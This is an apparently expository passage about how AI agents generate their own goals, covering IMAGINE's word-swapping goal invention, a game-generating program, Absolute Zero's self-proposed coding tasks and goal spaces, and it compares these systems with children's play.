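| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

When people had already made a game of some kind, the program could make another of that kind that raters liked about as much. Its games of new kinds were harder to understand and less fun. One of them combined two unrelated activities, throwing golf balls and placing blocks. The gap may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers left out the ten lowest-scoring games of new kinds. Games with higher scores were rated less creative, probably because typical games score higher.

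So it seems easy to produce new combinations but hard to tell which are worth having. The program learned to judge games from 98 human examples, and its judgments were least reliable for the games most unlike those examples. It also never plays the games, so it produces candidate goals without having any goals itself.

### Sentences the tutor never used

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an older program, IMAGINE, that both makes up goals and pursues them. IMAGINE controls a hand in a flat simulated world. Each scene has three objects, such as a dog, a cactus and a sofa. The hand can move around, grasp objects, and make some of them grow. Animals grow if they get food or water, but plants need water. After each attempt, a second program that plays the part of a parent describes what happened in short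 sentences, such as "grasp red cat". IMAGINE adds each sentence to its list of goals.

IMAGINE can also make up sentences. If two sentences differ in only one word, it treats the two words as interchangeable and swaps them in other sentences.

| Sentence heard | Words it can now swap | Goals it can now set |
|---|---|---|
| grasp red lion | none | 1 |
| grasp green tree | none | 2 |
| grow red lion | grasp and grow | 4 |
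| grasp red tree | also red and green, lion and tree | 8 |

After the third sentence, the machine can set itself the goal "grow green tree", which nobody has mentioned. After the fourth, half of its goals are ones that nobody has mentioned.

To find out whether this helps, the researchers chose some sentences that the simulated parent never used, even when IMAGINE did what they described. IMAGINE succeeded at these goals 76% of the time, averaged over ten runs, compared with 51% for a version that could not make up goals. Adding random strings of words to its goals did not produce this improvement. When the parent was present for only a random tenth of the attempts, IMAGINE did about as well as the version that could not make up goals did with the parent always there.

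Growing plants is the best example. The parent talked about growing animals but never about growing plants. When the researchers first gave IMAGINE the goal of growing a plant, it brought food as often as water, as it would for an animal. Once it began to set itself this goal, it brought water more and more often. It had learned its goal-achievement function from descriptions of other things, yet the function correctly registered success only when IMAGINE brought water. IMAGINE had therefore set itself a goal that the parent had never mentioned, and it could tell when it had succeeded.

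IMAGINE also had plenty of help from the researchers, who designed its network to treat a scene as a set of separate objects with the same kinds of features. With a more ordinary network, the ability to make up goals brought no benefit (15% success with it and 17% without). Only about 45% of the goals IMAGINE made up were achievable. "Grow red lamp" follows the pattern but can't be achieved, though IMAGINE did bring supplies to furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll.

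The swaps also have a strict limit. They never add a word or make a sentence longer, and the parent's sentences have at most four words. If the program had heard 50 different words, it could never have more than

50 + 50² + 50³ + 50⁴ = 6,377,550

goals, most of them nonsense. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) praises IMAGINE for coming up with goals that its tutor did not mention, but adds that it learns only simple sentence patterns and is not fully proficient in language.

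"Grow green tree" is clearly a newly combined goal. There is a weak case that IMAGINE also gained a concept, PLANT. Its input gives each object's type but not its category, so it had to learn from the parent's sentences which objects count as plants. The result is a learned feature like those in other neural networks. But the input included the types from the beginning, so PLANT could be a long combination such as CACTUS OR TREE OR FLOWER, and a defender of Fodor's 1975 argument would not count it as a new primitive.

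An agent's list of goals can also grow without any invention. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put an agent in a simulated kitchen that it perceives only through text. Its goals are phrases that might occur in the description of the room, such as "a substance called sodium chloride", and it succeeds if the phrase appears word for word. To see a phrase about steam, it may have to fill a cup, put the cup on the stove and turn the stove on. When the agent comes across something that another program (the "social peer") classifies as relevant, that program labels it and the phrase is added to the list.

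The agent's list of goals therefore becomes increasingly similar to the peer's. The agent may make steam in a way its designers didn't expect, but the peer had the goal of making steam first. Teodorescu and colleagues mention combining known goals as another way to discover things, but their experiments mostly concern accidental discoveries and using easy goals as steps to hard ones.

### Language models that set their own tasks

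More recent systems replace the word swaps with a language model. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, a model writes programming tasks for itself and learns by trying to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose that the program sorts a list of numbers and returns the second smallest, the input is 5, 2, 9 and the output is 5. There are three types of task, and each hides one of the three parts:

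- Given the program and the input, find the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, find a program that connects them.

A computer checks the answers by running the code. To teach the model which tasks to propose, the designers reward it according to the share p of its attempts at a task that succeed:

reward for proposing = 1 − p if p is greater than 0, and 0 if p = 0.

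In Absolute Zero, a model gets a reward of 0.75 for proposing a task that it solves in two attempts out of eight, and nothing for a task that it always or never solves. This leads it to prefer tasks that are hard but not impossible, which is a little like the children's preference for searching twelve drawers instead of one. But the designers wrote the model's preference into its reward, whereas nobody told the children to want a longer search.

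The "zero" in the name means people supplied no training tasks. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including many programs, before it proposed any tasks.

Although the model has only three fixed types of task, the second includes any task whose solution a program can check. For example, the model could write a program that returns TRUE only if its input is a legal chess game that ends when a pawn gives checkmate, and then search for an input that makes it return TRUE. That program would be a goal-achievement function, and the model could write one for anything computable. The model's expressive power is therefore about as great as it could be, but in practice it is limited by which tasks it is likely to propose. It also cannot set a goal about anything outside the computer, such as getting a ball into a bin, because its tests apply only to data it has written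 itself.

In other systems, a language model also creates the environment. Davidson and colleagues point to work in which language models write reward functions or descriptions of whole environments. One of these systems, OMNI-EPIC (2024), creates environments in code and chooses among ideas using a model of what people find interesting. A system of this kind can make a new environment for each task, whereas IMAGINE's designers supplied a single one. But its judgement of what is worth trying imitates human judgement, as it did in the program that generated bedroom games.

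The next table compares the cases.

| Case | Supplied from outside | Test of success | What guides the choice | What came out | How the goals are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children fetching stickers | room, spiral, target, suggestion to play | reaching the box, plus their own condition | what they enjoy | extra laps, walking backwards | newly combined |
| People in the simulated bedroom | toys, three rules for games | scoring rules they wrote | their own taste | 98 games | newly combined |
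| Davidson and colleagues' program | a language for games, 98 examples | an interpreter for that language | likeness to human games | 2,000 games | newly combined, but not adopted |
| IMAGINE | world, object features, descriptions | a function it learned | an even chance of a heard or an imagined goal | goals its tutor never mentioned | newly combined |
| Agent in the text kitchen | world, labels from the peer | matching a phrase | a draw from its list | the peer's own goals | newly adopted |
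| Absolute Zero | a trained language model, three task types | running the code | a reward for difficulty | programming tasks without limit | newly combined |

No case in the table clearly needed a new primitive, but the studies were not designed to find one. Adults who take part in a forty-minute experiment already have nearly all the concepts they will ever have. Experimenters can recognise a goal only if they can describe it, and in most of these studies they had written the language for describing goals beforehand.

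### From single goals to goal spaces

Sigaud and colleagues distinguish generating goals from generating goal spaces. For example, a robot that can aim for any position in a room has one goal space. If it discovers that some things roll, and starts to set itself goals about how far they should roll, it has a second. If it then notices that rolling things make different sounds on different floors, it might get a third.

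Sigaud and colleagues add that an agent which generates goal spaces from its own experience needs an environment rich enough to provide them. They also suggest a test for goals of any kind: plot the total number of new goals an agent has set over time. If the curve levels off, the agent is not open-ended, but if it keeps rising, even slowly, the agent may be. Someone still has to decide what counts as new. IMAGINE fails this test because its tutor describes a world with only 256 achievable goals and the possible word swaps soon run out.

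On a more generous description, experience changes the set of goals IMAGINE can generate. At first it can set no goals about growing, and after it hears "grow red lion" it can set several. But the word "grow" came from the tutor. In the terms of Sigaud and colleagues, IMAGINE is a teachable agent, meaning that other agents can influence how it generates goals. They expect open-endedness to be easier for teachable agents than for agents that have to find every new goal space without help.

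Some agents learn a goal space without words. They learn a compact code from many images of their surroundings and use points in this code as goals. The goal space comes from experience and is not written by hand. However, the agent usually learns a single code, and Colas and colleagues object that such agents can only aim for the kinds of effect they have already produced. An agent that has seen a ball on the floor and on the bed may aim for other places on either one, but it has no obvious way to aim for a ball in a bin if it has never seen one there.

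Language models that write code are better candidates, because a short program can define a whole goal space. A model might write a program that sets the goal of finding a number with exactly n divisors, for any n, and then write another that defines a family of goals about something else. Absolute Zero could produce tasks like these, but its ability to do so comes mainly from its earlier training on human text and only partly from the results of trying its own tasks. We could also count all these goals as members of one enormous space, the set of programs the model can write, so it is more useful to ask where the changes in its proposals come from.

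None of the systems above clearly keeps generating goal spaces from its own experience, as Sigaud and colleagues describe. In 2023 they left the question of how an agent discovers new goal spaces to future work. A system that could do this would have to notice a new way in which things can vary, build a test for it, and have some reason to care. The network that learned to respond to small red blocks did the first, and IMAGINE did something like the second when it learned to recognise a plant growing. The third is difficult for every program in the table, because people either wrote its preferences or provided the examples it learned them from.

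People do seem to generate goal spaces, though slowly. A child who learns to count gains a family of goals at once. But she gets the count list from other people, so she is a teachable agent too.

### Borrowed words and borrowed games

IMAGINE learned its entire vocabulary from its tutor, yet it produced goals that the tutor had never mentioned. Researchers could be sure of this because they knew every sentence IMAGINE had heard. Nobody has that knowledge about a language model trained on a large part of the internet. If such a model proposes a game in which you throw slippers at a lampshade, somebody may already have written about that very game, since people have written about throwing, slippers and lampshades millions of times. This is a good reason not to be impressed by any single proposal, but it does not show that the model copies all its goals from human text.

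The sceptic could reply that the model's taste, like its words, comes from people. This seems more serious than borrowing words, because someone who recombines old concepts in a new way may still be inventing, while a system that picks whatever people would have picked is closer to guessing what they would like. The ratings of the bedroom games partly support this complaint, since the program did well near human examples and worse away from them. However, Absolute Zero's preference for tasks it can only sometimes solve does not imitate anyone's taste. It depends on the model's own record of success, so it changes as the model improves, without anyone rewriting it.

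A sceptic can make nearly the same argument about people. A girl who throws a ball into a bin has probably seen basketball, and she may have heard an adult say "first to ten". Colas and colleagues say that children use language to absorb thousands of years of their culture's experience within a few years. They also cite the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that children talk to themselves as they play, and do so more when a task is hard. He thought they were using language to form new plans and goals. If so, even a child playing alone forms her goals with language she learned from other people.

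Chu and Schulz's experiments partly answer this question. Children learn the rules of hopscotch from others, but the children in these experiments who walked backwards round the spiral, or went round it five times, made up a restriction for a task they had never seen before. Their culture gave them walking games in general, and perhaps the idea that a game should be difficult, but it can hardly have given them a rule about that spiral. The same argument applies to IMAGINE, whose tutor gave it "grow" and "tree" but not "grow green tree". Anyone who accepts the argument for children but rejects it for machines has to explain why the two cases differ.

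One possible explanation is that the child wants to go round again and the program does not want anything. The studies can't support this by themselves, because they measured what children did and not how they felt. We can observe that the child drops the game when it bores her and changes it when it gets too easy. IMAGINE, by contrast, picks between heard and imagined goals with a fixed probability, however well or badly things go. Absolute Zero does respond to its own success, but it cannot choose to give up programming.

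Whether a goal counts as new also depends on whose history we compare it with. An observer who knows every game ever played will find very little new in the games a child makes up. Philosophers who ask whether a person can come to have a goal she could not have had before are interested in her own history, and by that standard a girl who reinvents basketball without having heard of it has invented something new. A language model that produces the same game has a weaker claim to have invented it, because its training text is part of its history and may well describe the game.

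Researchers could test this by restricting a language model's training text, as IMAGINE's designers restricted their tutor's descriptions. They would remove every description of throwing games but leave in plenty about balls, bins, throwing and keeping count. Then they would put the trained model in the simulated bedroom and ask it for a game. If it suggested throwing the ball into the bin, it could not have copied the idea from an account of basketball, though it would still have learned the words "ball", "bin" and "throw" from people.
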